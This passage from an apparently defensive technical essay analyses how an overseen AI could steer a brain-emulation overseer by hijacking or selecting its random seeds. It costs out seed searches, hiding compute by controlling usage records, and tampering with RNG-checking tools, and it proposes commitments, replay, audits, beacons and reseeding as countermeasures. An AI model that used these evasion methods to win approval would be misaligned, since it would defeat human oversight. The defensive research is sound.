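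A brain's decision depends on more than the number of releases, because some synapses excite the next neuron and others inhibit it. A supplier who made all synapses more active would strengthen both excitation and inhibition. Dalgleish and colleagues cite an experiment in which strong stimulation of a single pyramidal neuron recruited about 2 percent of nearby excitatory neurons but about 30 percent of nearby inhibitory ones. To favour approval, the supplier would have to know which synapses support it at that moment.

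Exactly which neurons are active may not matter much for simple detection. Dalgleish and colleagues did not deliberately target the same neurons from day to day, and their trained mice still noticed when a group fired together. But reporting unusual activity is much simpler than choosing between two arguments.

### Steering a language model through its draws

The closest published experiment to steering a mind through its random numbers used language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a table of probabilities for the next token, and a program called the sampler then uses a random draw between 0 and 1 to pick one, so whoever sets the draw chooses the token. Suppose the table gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "perhaps" 0.1. A draw below 0.6 gives "yes", a draw from 0.6 up to 0.9 gives "no", and anything higher gives "perhaps".

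*Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the sampler's draws while leaving the model, the prompt and the probabilities unchanged. The attacking software had to read the probability table but didn't need to know the model's weights. In 538 of 540 trials on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it produced exactly the chosen text, token for token. In both failures, the desired token had a probability below one in ten million, too small for the number format to represent reliably.

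The attack also succeeded in all 720 trials on four larger models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some of them had been trained to follow human preferences, but this made no difference, because such training changes the probabilities in the table, while the attack manipulates the random draw from that table.

You et al. write that checks on the model's weights, inputs and probabilities would not detect the attack. But the text itself could reveal it. If the attacker forced ten tokens that each had a probability of 0.001, the chance of drawing them all without tampering would be 10⁻³⁰, a surprisal of 69 nats. An auditor who had kept the probability tables could easily spot this.

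The team then tested a defence. In a separate set of 100 trials, the attack worked every time with the ordinary generator and never when the sampler took its draws from a card that measures quantum fluctuations. Nobody can predict such measurements, but the defence works only if the software passes them on unchanged. You et al. concede that an attacker who controls the call to a cryptographic generator can return any number, however strong the algorithm is. The same applies to a call that is supposed to fetch a quantum number.

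They answer that tampering with the card would require access to the hardware or its driver, which is harder to get than access to a software library. That is a reasonable defence against a stranger who slips bad code into a shared library. But an overseen AI that built the emulation's software or runs its machines might already have the access it needs.

The tested system also measured 50 million quantum numbers in advance and stored them on disk. The security proof for these numbers assumes that the attacker's knowledge was fixed before the measurement. But an attacker with a program that could read the file would know the numbers before they were used, and a program that could write to the file could replace them. A brain emulation that used 10¹⁴ draws a second would use up the file in half a microsecond.

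A text sampler is far easier to steer than an emulated brain. Each draw determines one token, and the table shows in advance what every possible draw would do. The attacker sees the result immediately and can set the next draw accordingly. In an emulated brain, a single draw affects one synapse, and the decision may come minutes and quadrillions of draws later. No table links those draws to approval or refusal, so the attacker would need a forward model to work out their effect.

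### Does chaos protect the overseer?

Chaos seems to rule out such a model. If one extra spike changes the whole network's later activity, a supplier can't tell whether a particular nudge will lead to approval or refusal. This is the strongest objection to the threat, and people who hope to control the weather face the same problem. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, point out that chaos allows a small intervention to have a large effect on the atmosphere but also makes that effect hard to forecast. They criticise earlier studies for testing interventions as if forecasts stayed accurate indefinitely.

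One solution is to run many forecasts, choose a nudge that works in them, and repeat this as new measurements arrive. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried this on Lorenz's chaotic model, which has three variables. The model's path circles within one of two regions, or "wings", and switches between them at irregular times. They tried to keep it in one wing. The controller received only noisy measurements and intervened whenever any of its three forecasts showed a switch.

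Nudges worked well even at about 3 percent of the typical measurement error when the forecasts covered about four loops of the path. They rarely worked with forecasts shorter than two and a half loops. Random nudges were ineffective, so the controller succeeded because its nudges were well chosen. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) later used small planned nudges to avoid extreme events in another chaotic model, with only partial observations.

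Sawada and colleagues applied a related method to a realistic simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, the controller compared 100 forecasts and removed water vapour from selected places near the surface. The aim was to raise the pressure at the storm's centre, which weakens the wind. Five of the six versions succeeded, and the one limited to the fewest places failed. The interventions amounted to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by a quarter to a half, so they were not tiny. The overall success rate is unknown.

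Unlike a meteorologist, the supplier of an emulation could have an exact copy of the system, including its current state, its inputs and its upcoming random draws. If the software also adds numbers in a fixed order, a trial run on the copy gives the same result as the real run, so chaos doesn't prevent the supplier from searching for draws that lead to a particular decision.

Without an exact copy of the emulation, a supplier would have to use an approximate model, and chaos severely limits how far ahead such a model can forecast. Suppose that small errors grow tenfold every 50 milliseconds, the rate assumed earlier for rounding errors. A model that starts with errors of 1 percent can't forecast the detailed activity beyond about 100 milliseconds, and making it a thousand times more accurate adds only another 150 milliseconds. The supplier therefore couldn't choose individual draws to steer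 a decision several minutes away.

A steady, coordinated push might still work, because it doesn't depend on the network following one exact path. In the rat simulations, whisker signals produced reliable responses even though the circuit remained chaotic. A rough model might also predict how often the overseer would approve a request. That would help an AI choose which requests to make, but not which seeds to use, because the model couldn't predict individual decisions.

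### The price of a search

With an exact copy, the main limit is cost. On average, a search costs:

(1/p) × (simulated hours per trial) × (cost per simulated hour)

An hour of emulated thought costs $8,000 to $40,000 by the earlier estimates, so a ten-minute trial would cost about $1,300 to $6,700, and a ten-second trial about $22 to $111.

| Natural probability of the outcome | Average trials | Cost with ten-minute trials | Cost with ten-second trials |
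|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | $4,400 to $22,000 | $74 to $370 |
| 0.01 | 100 | $130,000 to $670,000 | $2,200 to $11,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | $1.3 million to $6.7 million | $22,000 to $110,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | $1.3 billion to $6.7 billion | $22 million to $110 million |

The lower prices apply when the result depends on one brief step, such as whether the overseer notices a dangerous line of code, and the supplier can start each trial just before that step. For a close call, either price is small compared with what an AI company might gain from an approval. For a one-in-a-million outcome that depends on a long deliberation, the price would deter almost anyone. Cheaper computing would weaken this protection only gradually, since a tenfold fall in cost lets the supplier reach outcomes that are ten times rarer, which is equivalent to 3.3 more bits of choice.

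A search of a thousand ten-minute trials, run at five times human speed, would also keep 20,000 chips busy for about 33 hours. The owners would probably notice, unless the AI running the search also managed the machines and their usage records.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the connections between chips now limit large brain simulations more than processing speed does. Trial runs of the same brain would start with the same wiring, so a machine might be able to save resources by storing the wiring once and running several seeds together. Nobody has tested how much this would save for a human-scale emulation.

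Simplified neurons take less computing power to run, and the simulations closest to human scale already use them. But a simplified copy would soon diverge from the real emulation, so it couldn't show which seed would lead to approval. It might still reveal which kinds of request were close calls. That depends on which biological details affect a person's judgement. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which details a faithful emulation needs.

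The biggest unknown is p. Nobody knows how many of an overseer's real decisions would be close enough for a search that takes little compute, or how many would depend on a brief step that could go either way. Researchers could begin with a small simulated network that makes a simple choice, restart it thousands of times from one saved state with a new seed each time, and count how often the answer changes.

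## Published seeds, replay and repeated runs

Restarting an emulation from a saved state could help its defenders as well as researchers. Each restart under a new seed gives another answer that the overseer might have given, so many restarts show whether an approval was typical or a fluke. Before that, the builders need to know that any single run was honest. They could take these steps, in this order:

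1. Publish the generator. It should be a cryptographic one that experts have studied for years, such as AES applied to a counter. Nobody can then work out future draws from past ones, and a backdoor like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG becomes unlikely.
2. Derive any constants in the generator by a fixed public rule, so that nobody can choose them for a hidden property.
3. Commit to the code, the brain's starting state and the inputs. A commitment is a published value, usually a hash, that binds someone to a choice before they reveal it. It stops anyone from adjusting these things later to suit the seed.
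4. Fix the seed only then. Nobody can test a seed that doesn't exist yet, and once it exists there is nothing left to adjust. This prevents selection.
5. Log every input and the exact simulated time at which it arrives. An operator then can't slip in an extra message, or blame a mismatch on one that nobody recorded.
6. Replay the run on machines that other people built. If someone altered draws in the original run, the replay will come out differently. This exposes substitution.

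Nobody has tried this with a brain emulation, but steps 3 and 4 have precedents, several of which appear in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026). Under RFC 3797, a procedure for picking committee members at random, the organisers publish the list of candidates before the agreed public random inputs exist. Election auditors list the ballots before they draw the seed that decides which ones to check. A NIST project describes a similar method for audits:

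seed = Hash(S ‖ R)

S is a statement published in advance, R is a random value that appears later, and ‖ means joining the two. For an emulation, S would contain the hashes of the code, the brain state and the inputs.

The brain state could fill petabytes, which would make its hash hard to check. The builders could divide the state into blocks, hash each block, and then hash the results in pairs until one value remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets an auditor check one block without downloading the rest.

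### Shopping for constants

A public rule for choosing constants gives less protection than it seems to. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) is a mock guide to sabotaging the elliptic curves used in encryption. Its saboteur, Jerry, sets the standard and secretly knows of a weakness that affects a small share of curves. As a harmless stand-in for the weakness, the paper uses constants that contain the characters BADA55.

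Some users will accept an elliptic curve if its main constant is the hash of a published seed. An attacker can try many seeds, pick one that gives a curve they want, and claim it was the first they tried. Researchers looked for a constant that began with BADA55EC, which happens by chance once in 2³² tries. The curve also had to pass the public security tests, which roughly one in 2¹⁵ does, so the search needed about 2⁴⁷, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴, hashes on average. A cluster of 41 graphics cards, each computing 170 million hashes a second, found such a curve within seven hours.

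More suspicious users want constants that come from a famous number such as π, which cryptographers call nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers, but Jerry can still choose the procedure. Bernstein and colleagues list ten variants of one hash function, three plausible seed lengths and several ways of stepping from one seed to the next. They began their own search with 17 natural constants. Assuming four ways of stepping, that gives 10 × 3 × 4 × 17 = 2,040 procedures, or about 11 bits of choice, and each procedure looks innocent by itself. They conclude that Jerry could plausibly target a weakness that affects one curve in a million, which takes about 20 bits of choice.

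A published rule is also useless unless someone runs it and checks the result. According to the BADA55 Research Team, the published procedure for the Brainpool curves, a widely known German set, does not generate the published curves. In one of those curves, the last 24 hexadecimal digits of the first constant are also the first 24 digits of the second. The team attributes both problems to an overcomplicated method of choosing the hash inputs, not to sabotage.

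The emulation's builders would do best to avoid choosing constants by adopting, unchanged, a generator that became a standard before their project began. If they do need new constants, a public rule for generating them still blocks some backdoors completely. If both points in Dual_EC_DRBG had come from hashes, nobody would have known the secret number d, however many versions the designer had tried. Trying many versions works only when some share of the candidates are weak by chance.

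### One commitment, one seed

Steps 3 and 4 also fail if the supplier can go back and commit again. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) measured how quickly this can be done. In their system, a company running a language model commits to the intermediate results of a calculation, and a random challenge then picks which parts the company has to prove. If the challenge depends only on the commitment, a dishonest company can commit, see which parts the challenge would pick, and start over until the challenge misses the false ones. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

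An emulation would have the same weakness if its seed were just the hash of the committed files. An overseen AI that wrote the code could change a comment to get a new seed, run a trial, and repeat until the overseer approved. The later value R in NIST's formula prevents this, because nobody can compute the seed while the files can still be changed.

The supplier might also register many commitments before R appears and use the best one, or choose among several past values of R. Lim and Yong therefore require a single accepted commitment for each session, recorded before the challenge exists, and they treat any retry as part of the original request. The equivalent rule for an emulation is that a crashed run must restart with the same seed and inputs. It will then reach the same answer, so the operator gains nothing by crashing it.

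*VeriLLM* (2025) takes its random value from a hash of every participant's commitment. This prevents participants who commit early from steering the value. But the last participant can see the other commitments and try several versions of their own before posting one, unless the system hides all commitments until everyone has submitted.

A conversation is harder to commit to in advance than a single request, because the AI's second message depends on the overseer's first reply. The builders could make the AI submit its whole case at the start. Otherwise, they would have to record each message and then draw a new seed before showing the message to the overseer.

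### What exact replay requires

Auditors can't check a chaotic network by accepting a nearly identical replay, although engineers often do this with large calculations, because a difference in the last digit soon produces a different run. Accepting any run that honest hardware could have produced would also let the operator try several numbers of processors and keep the run that ends in approval. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites a related attack on language models, in which somebody tampers with a model so that harmless rounding differences lead to different outputs.

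Exact replay requires the computer to add numbers in a fixed order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that language models run repeatedly on Nvidia chips gave bit-for-bit identical results as long as five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the model's weights, the way the chips shared the work, the software versions, and the number of requests the chips processed together. The exceptions were models whose software used "atomic" additions, where parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

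In an emulation, spikes arriving from different processors could cause the same trouble. The program could sort them by sender and time before adding up their effects. It could also use whole numbers, which give the same total in any order, but the emulation might then replay perfectly and still not think like the person it came from. Lim and Yong ran into a similar problem with a whole-number version of a language model. Their first attempt rounded one set of values too coarsely, and the model wrote nonsense. After they fixed this, its top choice for the next token matched the original model's about 85 percent of the time.

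The two machines also need the same code for converting draws and computing release probabilities. Cankaya found that sines and exponentials differ slightly between mathematical libraries and between chips. If the two machines compute release probabilities that differ by 10⁻⁷, a typical rounding error in single precision, a synapse behaves differently on them whenever its draw falls between the two values. With 10¹⁴ draws per simulated second, this happens about ten million times per simulated second. In double precision the difference is about 10⁻¹⁶, so it happens roughly once every 100 simulated seconds, which is still too often.

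The program should label each draw by synapse and time, so that the order in which processors request numbers doesn't matter. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that changing the order of computation can alter the random sequence even when the seed is fixed.

### Finding stray random calls

All this assumes that every random number in the program comes from the committed generator. A large simulator might contain thousands of calls to random functions, some in libraries that nobody on the project wrote. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveyed machine-learning software and found many unsafe practices. Keras, a popular library, uses the fixed text "global_seed" as its default seed. TensorFlow Federated takes the seed for some of its privacy noise from the server's clock. An attacker who knew the starting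 time to within ten seconds would need to try only about ten million seeds.

Their tool, RNGGuard, looks for such calls in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. It analyses the source code to trace which functions depend on PyTorch's basic random functions. When the program runs, RNGGuard replaces the unsafe calls with its own versions. In static mode, it supplies a generator seeded by the operating system wherever the program hasn't supplied one, and uses a cryptographic generator for privacy noise. In dynamic mode, it also tests the numbers statistically, 100 at a time, and warns if a result at least as extreme would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

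The static mode adds fairly little training time. One pass of ordinary training took 22 seconds instead of 15, or 47 percent longer, and training with privacy noise took 16.5 percent longer. The dynamic mode raised ordinary training to 132 seconds. For training with privacy noise, the paper reports an overhead of 650 percent in one place, but elsewhere it lists times of 55 and 571 seconds, which imply about 940 percent. Running the tests alongside the training cut the 571 seconds to 374, and testing only every tenth sequence cut it to 108.

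Prabhu and colleagues also altered a function that sets a network's starting weights so that it returned uniformly distributed numbers instead of normally distributed ones. RNGGuard detected the change both because the function called the wrong basic generator and because its output failed the test.

An emulation would need a modified version of RNGGuard. A fresh seed from the operating system makes replay impossible unless someone records it, so the tool would have to supply the committed seed. Its running tests would be of little use at this scale. At 10¹⁴ draws per simulated second, they would check 10¹² batches of 100, and an untampered generator would set off about ten billion false warnings in that second. RNGGuard also has to load before the libraries it protects, so an AI that controlled the machine could load its own code first or edit the tool. The source-code search is the most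 useful part, because it would find random-number calls that honest programmers had forgotten.

### Replay in language models

The closest existing practice is the replay of language models, which was unreliable at first but has improved quickly since 2025. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked its most likely token. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab with finding the main cause. A server processes more requests together when it is busy, and the size of the batch changes the order in which numbers are added.

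Engineers can now remove this variation on a fixed set of machines. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of each batch constant, and *Vosti* (2026) provides machine-checked proofs that batching and caching leave the order of arithmetic unchanged. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the model run at full speed, replays a fixed window of recent tokens at intervals, and goes back if the replay doesn't match. Cankaya puts the slowdown from one early method at about 20 percent, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown from its own.

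Replay on different hardware is harder, and it matters more here because step 6 requires independently built machines. If both machines run a library that the overseen AI wrote, they will produce the same tampered result. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs on two separate H100 machines matched exactly, but an older A100 chip gave values that differed by about 10⁻⁷. A difference that small usually doesn't change which word a language model chooses. In an emulation where errors grow tenfold every 50 milliseconds, the rate assumed earlier, it would reach full size in 350 milliseconds.

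Two recent results suggest that exact agreement across chips is possible. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips, though only for one type of layer. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia chip, and it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in one block of a small language model. Writing the program took a lot of investigation and a 4-gigabyte table of one function's results, and the imitation probably needs at least ten times as much computation. An auditor could use such a program to check short stretches of an emulation on hardware that the AI had no part in building.

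### Checks that tolerate small differences

When runs can't be made to agree exactly, an auditor can use the seed to narrow down what an honest run could have produced. Karvonen and colleagues give the auditor the seed used by the company that ran the model. The auditor works out which token the model should have chosen at each point and scores how far the actual token falls short of that choice. More than 98 percent of tokens match exactly, and where they don't, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

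They tested how many tokens the checker needs to detect a wrong seed. They allowed at most 1 percent false alarms and used a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the hardest of their three models, the score was 0.67 after 10 tokens, 0.998 after 100 and 1.000 after 300.

Rare tampering was harder to catch. In another test on the same model, the sampler behaved properly 99 percent of the time and otherwise picked at random between the two most likely tokens. Its output was compared with honest results from several types of chip. The usual average score could not detect the tampering, but a score that focused on rare, large deviations detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens, about 100 of which came from the faulty step. An attacker who needed to change only five tokens would have a much better chance of escaping detection.

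This method works because the checker feeds the company's actual text back into the model, so one mismatch doesn't affect the next comparison. A replayed brain emulation has no such correction, so after one mismatch the two runs diverge permanently.

The decoupled replay that Nolte and colleagues used in their rat circuit might provide one, because it keeps a difference in one neuron from reaching the others. An auditor would feed each neuron the recorded spikes and the correct draws, and check that it fired at the recorded times. If 86 billion neurons each fired once a second and each spike took eight bytes, the record would grow by 0.7 terabytes per simulated second. Ten minutes would take about 410 terabytes, less than half the lowest estimate for the emulation's own memory. Nobody has used decoupled replay as a security check, but it looks more practical than matching an entire brain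 bit for bit across different chips.

### Checking only a sample

An auditor could save money by checking only some of the draws. If the auditor checks a randomly chosen fraction f, and somebody has altered m draws, the chance of finding at least one is:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − f)^m

| Altered draws | Chance that a 1 percent check finds one | Share to check for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 95 percent |
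| 10 | 10 percent | 26 percent |
| 90 | 60 percent | 3.3 percent |
| 1,000 | over 99.99 percent | 0.3 percent |

In the earlier example of 10,000 synapses, 90 changes shifted the total by three standard deviations. A 1 percent check would miss all 90 four times in ten.

Random sampling is much better at catching frequent cheating than rare cheating. Cankaya calculates that if 0.1 percent of a company's records are false, 3,200 random samples will catch at least one with 96 percent probability, however many records there are. But if somebody altered 90 of the 10¹⁴ draws in one simulated second, the chance that 3,200 samples would include an altered draw is about three in a billion.

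Repeated audits help only if the cheating is repeated too, and an AI that wants one approval has to escape only one audit. In the largest test by Lim and Yong, the system checked 3 of 161 randomly selectable parts of a calculation, which gives a 1.9 percent chance of finding a single false part. Reaching an even chance would take 37 independent audits of the same fault, and reaching 95 percent would take 160.

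The formula also assumes that the auditor picks draws one by one. If the auditor picks whole neurons, the natural choice with decoupled replay, an attacker can put all the changes in a few of them. A check of 1 percent of neurons has a 99 percent chance of missing ninety altered draws in a single neuron. The check also works only if the attacker doesn't know in advance which neurons the auditor will pick.

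For important decisions, a full replay is worth the extra cost over sampling. It covers every draw and costs about as much as the original run, or $1,300 to $6,700 for ten minutes at the prices estimated earlier. But even a full replay can't detect selection, because every draw is genuine. To detect selection afterwards, auditors have to compare the decision with what other seeds would have produced.

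### Running the decision again

Suppose that auditors restore the overseer to a saved state, present the same request under n new seeds, and count the approvals. The share of approvals is an estimate of p, the probability that the overseer would approve from that state. Its typical error is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If p is 0.2, ten runs give an error of about 0.13 and 100 runs about 0.04. Estimating the probability of a rare outcome takes many more runs. If none of 100 runs ends in approval, p could still be as high as 0.03.

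One approval that had a 20 percent chance of happening is not suspicious, but a series of them is. If ten independent decisions each have a 20 percent chance of favouring the AI, the probability that all ten do is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. Even if the auditors underestimated every chance and the true figure was 40 percent, the probability would be about 1 in 10,000.

Auditors can also combine decisions with different probabilities. They add up the estimated probabilities, p, to get the expected number of favourable outcomes, and the values of p(1 − p) to get the variance. Over 100 close calls at 50 percent each, they would expect 50 favourable outcomes with a standard deviation of 5, so 65 would be three standard deviations above the expected number. They should decide in advance which decisions to count. Otherwise they could find a suspicious pattern in honest records, much as the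 research agents tested by Gunsilius and colleagues found effects in data that had none.

The results of repeated runs depend heavily on which saved state the auditors restart from. Suppose an attacker chose a run in which the overseer missed the dangerous line of code from the earlier example. If the auditors restart just before the final answer, nearly every new run will end in approval and the decision will look sound. If they restart before the overseer begins to read, they will see how often it spots the line. The attacker might also have used an earlier conversation to shift the overseer's opinion, and the auditors would then have to restart from before that conversation.

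### Acting on the majority

The builders could also run the overseer an odd number of times under independent seeds and act on the majority decision.

| Chance that one run approves | Majority of 3 approves | Majority of 9 approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.03 percent | 1 in 80 million |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 2 percent |
| 45 percent | 43 percent | 38 percent |
| 70 percent | 78 percent | 90 percent |

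Taking a majority vote across repeated runs makes clear decisions safer but barely changes very close ones. It also limits the damage from one compromised machine. If an attacker controlled one of nine votes and each honest run had a 20 percent chance of approving, the chance of a majority approving would rise only from 2 percent to about 6 percent.

These benefits depend on who sets the seeds. If a supplier can choose all nine separately, it needs to find only five that lead to approval. With p = 0.2, finding each one takes five trials on average, or 25 in total. If a single value, fixed after the commitments, determines all nine seeds, the supplier cannot search for favourable ones. Even if it could choose that value, it would have to try about 50 sets of nine on average.

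The last row of the table shows that majority voting can make a miss more likely. All nine runs have the same knowledge and habits, so voting reduces random errors but not the bias that the runs share. If the overseer has a 70 percent chance of missing the dangerous line in each run, a majority of nine will miss it 90 percent of the time. For a task like this, the builders should act on anything that even one run finds. The chance that at least one of nine notices the line is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96 percent, and the overseer could then look at that line again in a fresh set of runs.

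Requiring all nine runs to approve would be the strictest rule, but it would block many good requests. A request with a 95 percent chance of approval in each run would pass only 63 percent of the time.

Nine ten-minute runs would cost about $12,000 to $60,000. The builders could afford that when deciding whether to release a powerful system, but it would be far too expensive for routine reviews. They could start with three runs and add more only if the results conflicted, as long as they set this rule in advance.

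### The ethics of running a mind many times

If emulated people are conscious, these checks also raise a moral problem. Nine runs would involve nine people who each spend ten minutes on a hard question, and at least eight of them might then stop existing or go on as separate people. Estimating one probability from a hundred runs would involve a hundred people. Some might be frightened, particularly if they understood the procedure.

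Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious, and even people who think it would be can disagree about what counts as a harm. An exact replay repeats the same thoughts in the same order. One could argue that it adds no new experience, or that a second hour of distress is as bad as the first. It is harder to argue that runs under new seeds add no new experience, because they soon contain different thoughts. Decoupled replay may avoid much of the problem. Its neurons no longer cause one another to fire, so it isn't an emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.

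The builders could ask the person for consent before the scan and ask the emulation again afterwards, keep the runs short, and save each final state so that every run can be resumed. The emulation's consent is less reassuring if refusing means being switched off. Skipping the repeated runs is also morally risky, because an attacker searching for a favourable seed might secretly run the same mind thousands of times.

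### When the AI knows the seed

Even if the builders follow all six steps, the overseen AI could predict the emulation's decisions if it learns the seed too early. With the seed and a copy of the emulation, it could search for a wording that wins approval, just as it could if the emulation had no noise. This could happen even with a sound generator, a complete log and an identical replay. A majority vote over repeated runs would lengthen the search but not prevent it. If each run has a probability of approval of p = 0.2, a majority of nine runs approves 2 percent of the time, so the AI would have to try about 50 wordings on average, assuming each wording gave an independent result.

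For this reason, the builders should publish the seed only after the run, and the AI should finalize its request before the seed exists. Keeping the seed secret during the run is difficult if the AI also administers the machines, because the seed has to be in their memory while the emulation is running. An AI that read the seed could not change a request it had already made, but it could use the seed to plan its next message in the same conversation. Repeated runs with seeds the AI had never seen might later show that the approval was a fluke, but the AI might already have acted on it by then.

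## Randomness supplied from outside

The builders could keep replacing the seed, using randomness from a source that the overseen AI neither built nor runs, such as a physical device, a public service or a group of people who each contribute a share. An AI that reads a seed from the emulation's memory could then predict the draws only until the next seed arrives.

### Devices that measure noise

A physical random number generator measures something that nobody can predict in practice, such as thermal noise in a circuit. These measurements are biased and may be slow, according to lecture slides from UC San Diego. A device therefore passes them through an extractor, often a hash function, which condenses many slightly biased bits into fewer, nearly uniform ones. If each raw bit has a 60 percent chance of being 1, an attacker who always guesses 1 will be right that often, so each bit provides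 only −log₂(0.6) ≈ 0.74 bits of unpredictability. The extractor then needs at least 348 raw bits to make a 256-bit seed, and more for a margin of safety.

Quantum devices work the same way but measure events that physics makes unpredictable, such as the detection of single photons. The buyer usually still has to trust the maker, because a device that played back a stored list of numbers would look the same from outside.

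Some hardware sources of randomness are fast. *Randomness generation* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) quotes David Johnston, who said in 2012 that the noise source behind Intel's RDRAND instruction delivered 3 gigabits per second, and who advised programmers to use RDRAND wherever they needed a random number. An emulation's builders should be wary of that advice, because if they followed it, whoever controlled the processor would control every random number the emulation used.

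### Why the builders can't ship in raw noise

The higher of the earlier estimates was 16 petabytes of draws per simulated second, or 1.28 × 10¹⁷ bits. If one device delivers 600 megabits per second, an emulation running at human speed needs:

1.28 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (6 × 10⁸) ≈ 213 million devices

Even with the lower estimate of 10¹⁴ draws, the emulation needs about 5 million devices. A programmer could reduce that to about 330,000 by comparing each draw with the release probability one bit at a time and stopping at the first bit that differs, which takes two bits on average. But auditors could replay the run only if somebody had recorded the noise, and ten simulated minutes of it would fill 15 petabytes, at least five times the emulation's own memory.

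Seeds are much easier to deliver. If the emulation receives a fresh 256-bit seed every 100 milliseconds and expands it locally with a cryptographic generator, it needs only 2.56 kilobits per simulated second. The seeds for ten minutes fit in 192 kilobytes. Someone who steals a seed learns only a tenth of a second of draws.

### Public beacons

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes fresh random values at fixed times. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes the one run by NIST, the US standards agency. Every 60 seconds it publishes a "pulse" of 512 random bits, made by combining the output of at least two generators, one of which detects photons. Each pulse carries a number, a time stamp, a signature and the hash of the previous pulse, so NIST can't change an old pulse without detection.

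In NIST's draft specification, each pulse also contains a commitment to the randomness in the next one. This stops the operator from adjusting its next value after seeing what other beacons publish. It also means NIST's machines hold the next value for about a minute before the public sees it. Users therefore have to trust NIST not to leak it, which some may hesitate to do because NIST also published Dual_EC_DRBG.

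The drand beacon spreads this trust over a group called the League of Entropy. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* lists 18 member organisations, including Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile. According to drand's *Cryptography*, the members' computers share a signing key that no single member knows. Each computer holds one point on a curve, and the key is the curve's value at zero.

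Suppose that the key is 5 and the curve is the line 5 + 3x. The first three members hold its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. One value alone reveals nothing about the key, but any two determine the line:

- Members 1 and 2: 2 × 8 − 11 = 5
- Members 1 and 3: (3 × 8 − 14) ÷ 2 = 5

In each round, the members use their shares of the key to make partial signatures on the same message. Anyone can combine enough of these into the full signature without the key ever being reconstructed. The hash of the full signature is the random value. Each round has only one valid signature, whichever members take part, so nobody can try several and pick one.

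A network that drand (2023) describes had 21 computers and needed 11 of them to produce a value. According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who controlled enough of the computers could compute every future value but could not change any. Giving the computers new shares of the key afterwards wouldn't help, because the key and the sequence of values would stay the same. An attacker could also knock other computers offline until its own partial signature was the last one missing. It would then see the value first and could delay its release.

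The main drand network publishes a random value every 3 seconds, and an older network publishes one every 30 seconds, according to drand's *quicknet is live* (2023). The League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed 100 percent uptime for the 90 days to 28 February 2026.

*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes CURBy, a beacon that relies on three parties. NIST measures entangled photons in a Bell test, which can certify that the results were unpredictable even if the light source isn't trusted. Computers at the University of Colorado turn the measurements into 512 nearly uniform bits, using an independent random value from drand. The university has to commit to its data before that value exists, so it can't try several versions. Each party records its steps in a hash chain that includes hashes from the others' chains,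 so it's hard for any of them to rewrite its own history. Users still have to trust the instruments that record the photons.

In its first 40 days, the quantum service, CURBy-Q, succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts and averaged 186 pulses a day. The photon detectors work for only about 17 hours a day because their cooling system has to be recycled, so one request each day takes about seven hours. A conventional companion service, CURBy-RNG, publishes 512 bits every minute.

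| Source | Output | Real time between outputs | Simulated time at five times human speed | Who could know a value early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST beacon | 512 bits | 60 seconds | 5 minutes | NIST |
| drand, main network | 256 bits | 3 seconds | 15 seconds | Enough members acting together |
| CURBy-Q | 512 bits | Usually 207 to 328 seconds | 17 to 27 minutes | The university, while processing the data |
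| Private device | Any length | As short as needed | As short as needed | Whoever makes or runs it |

A beacon protects well against selection, as long as the builders name the pulse they will use before it exists. But the overseen AI can read the pulse as soon as everyone else does. NIST warns users never to use its beacon's values as secret keys. If an emulation took its seeds directly from that beacon and ran at five times human speed, the AI would know the draws for five of the emulation's subjective minutes at a time.

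The builders could slow the emulation down to match the beacon. The emulation would have to run at a thirtieth of human speed for drand's pulses, which come every 3 seconds, to arrive every 100 simulated milliseconds. A ten-minute judgement would then take five hours and cost about $200,000, at $40,000 an hour for the chips.

### How often to change the seed

The reseeding interval, which is the simulated time between fresh seeds, should be short compared with the time over which noise can settle the decision. Suppose the overseer would approve a request 30 percent of the time, and noise affects the decision evenly from start to finish. The AI reads each seed as it arrives, works out exactly how the known draws will push the decision, and makes the request only when that push is among the most favourable tenth.

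| Reseeding interval | Chance of approval if a ten-second step decides | Chance of approval after ten minutes of deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 36 percent | 31 percent |
| 1 second | 51 percent | 33 percent |
| 15 seconds | 100 percent | 40 percent |
| 5 minutes | 100 percent | 83 percent |

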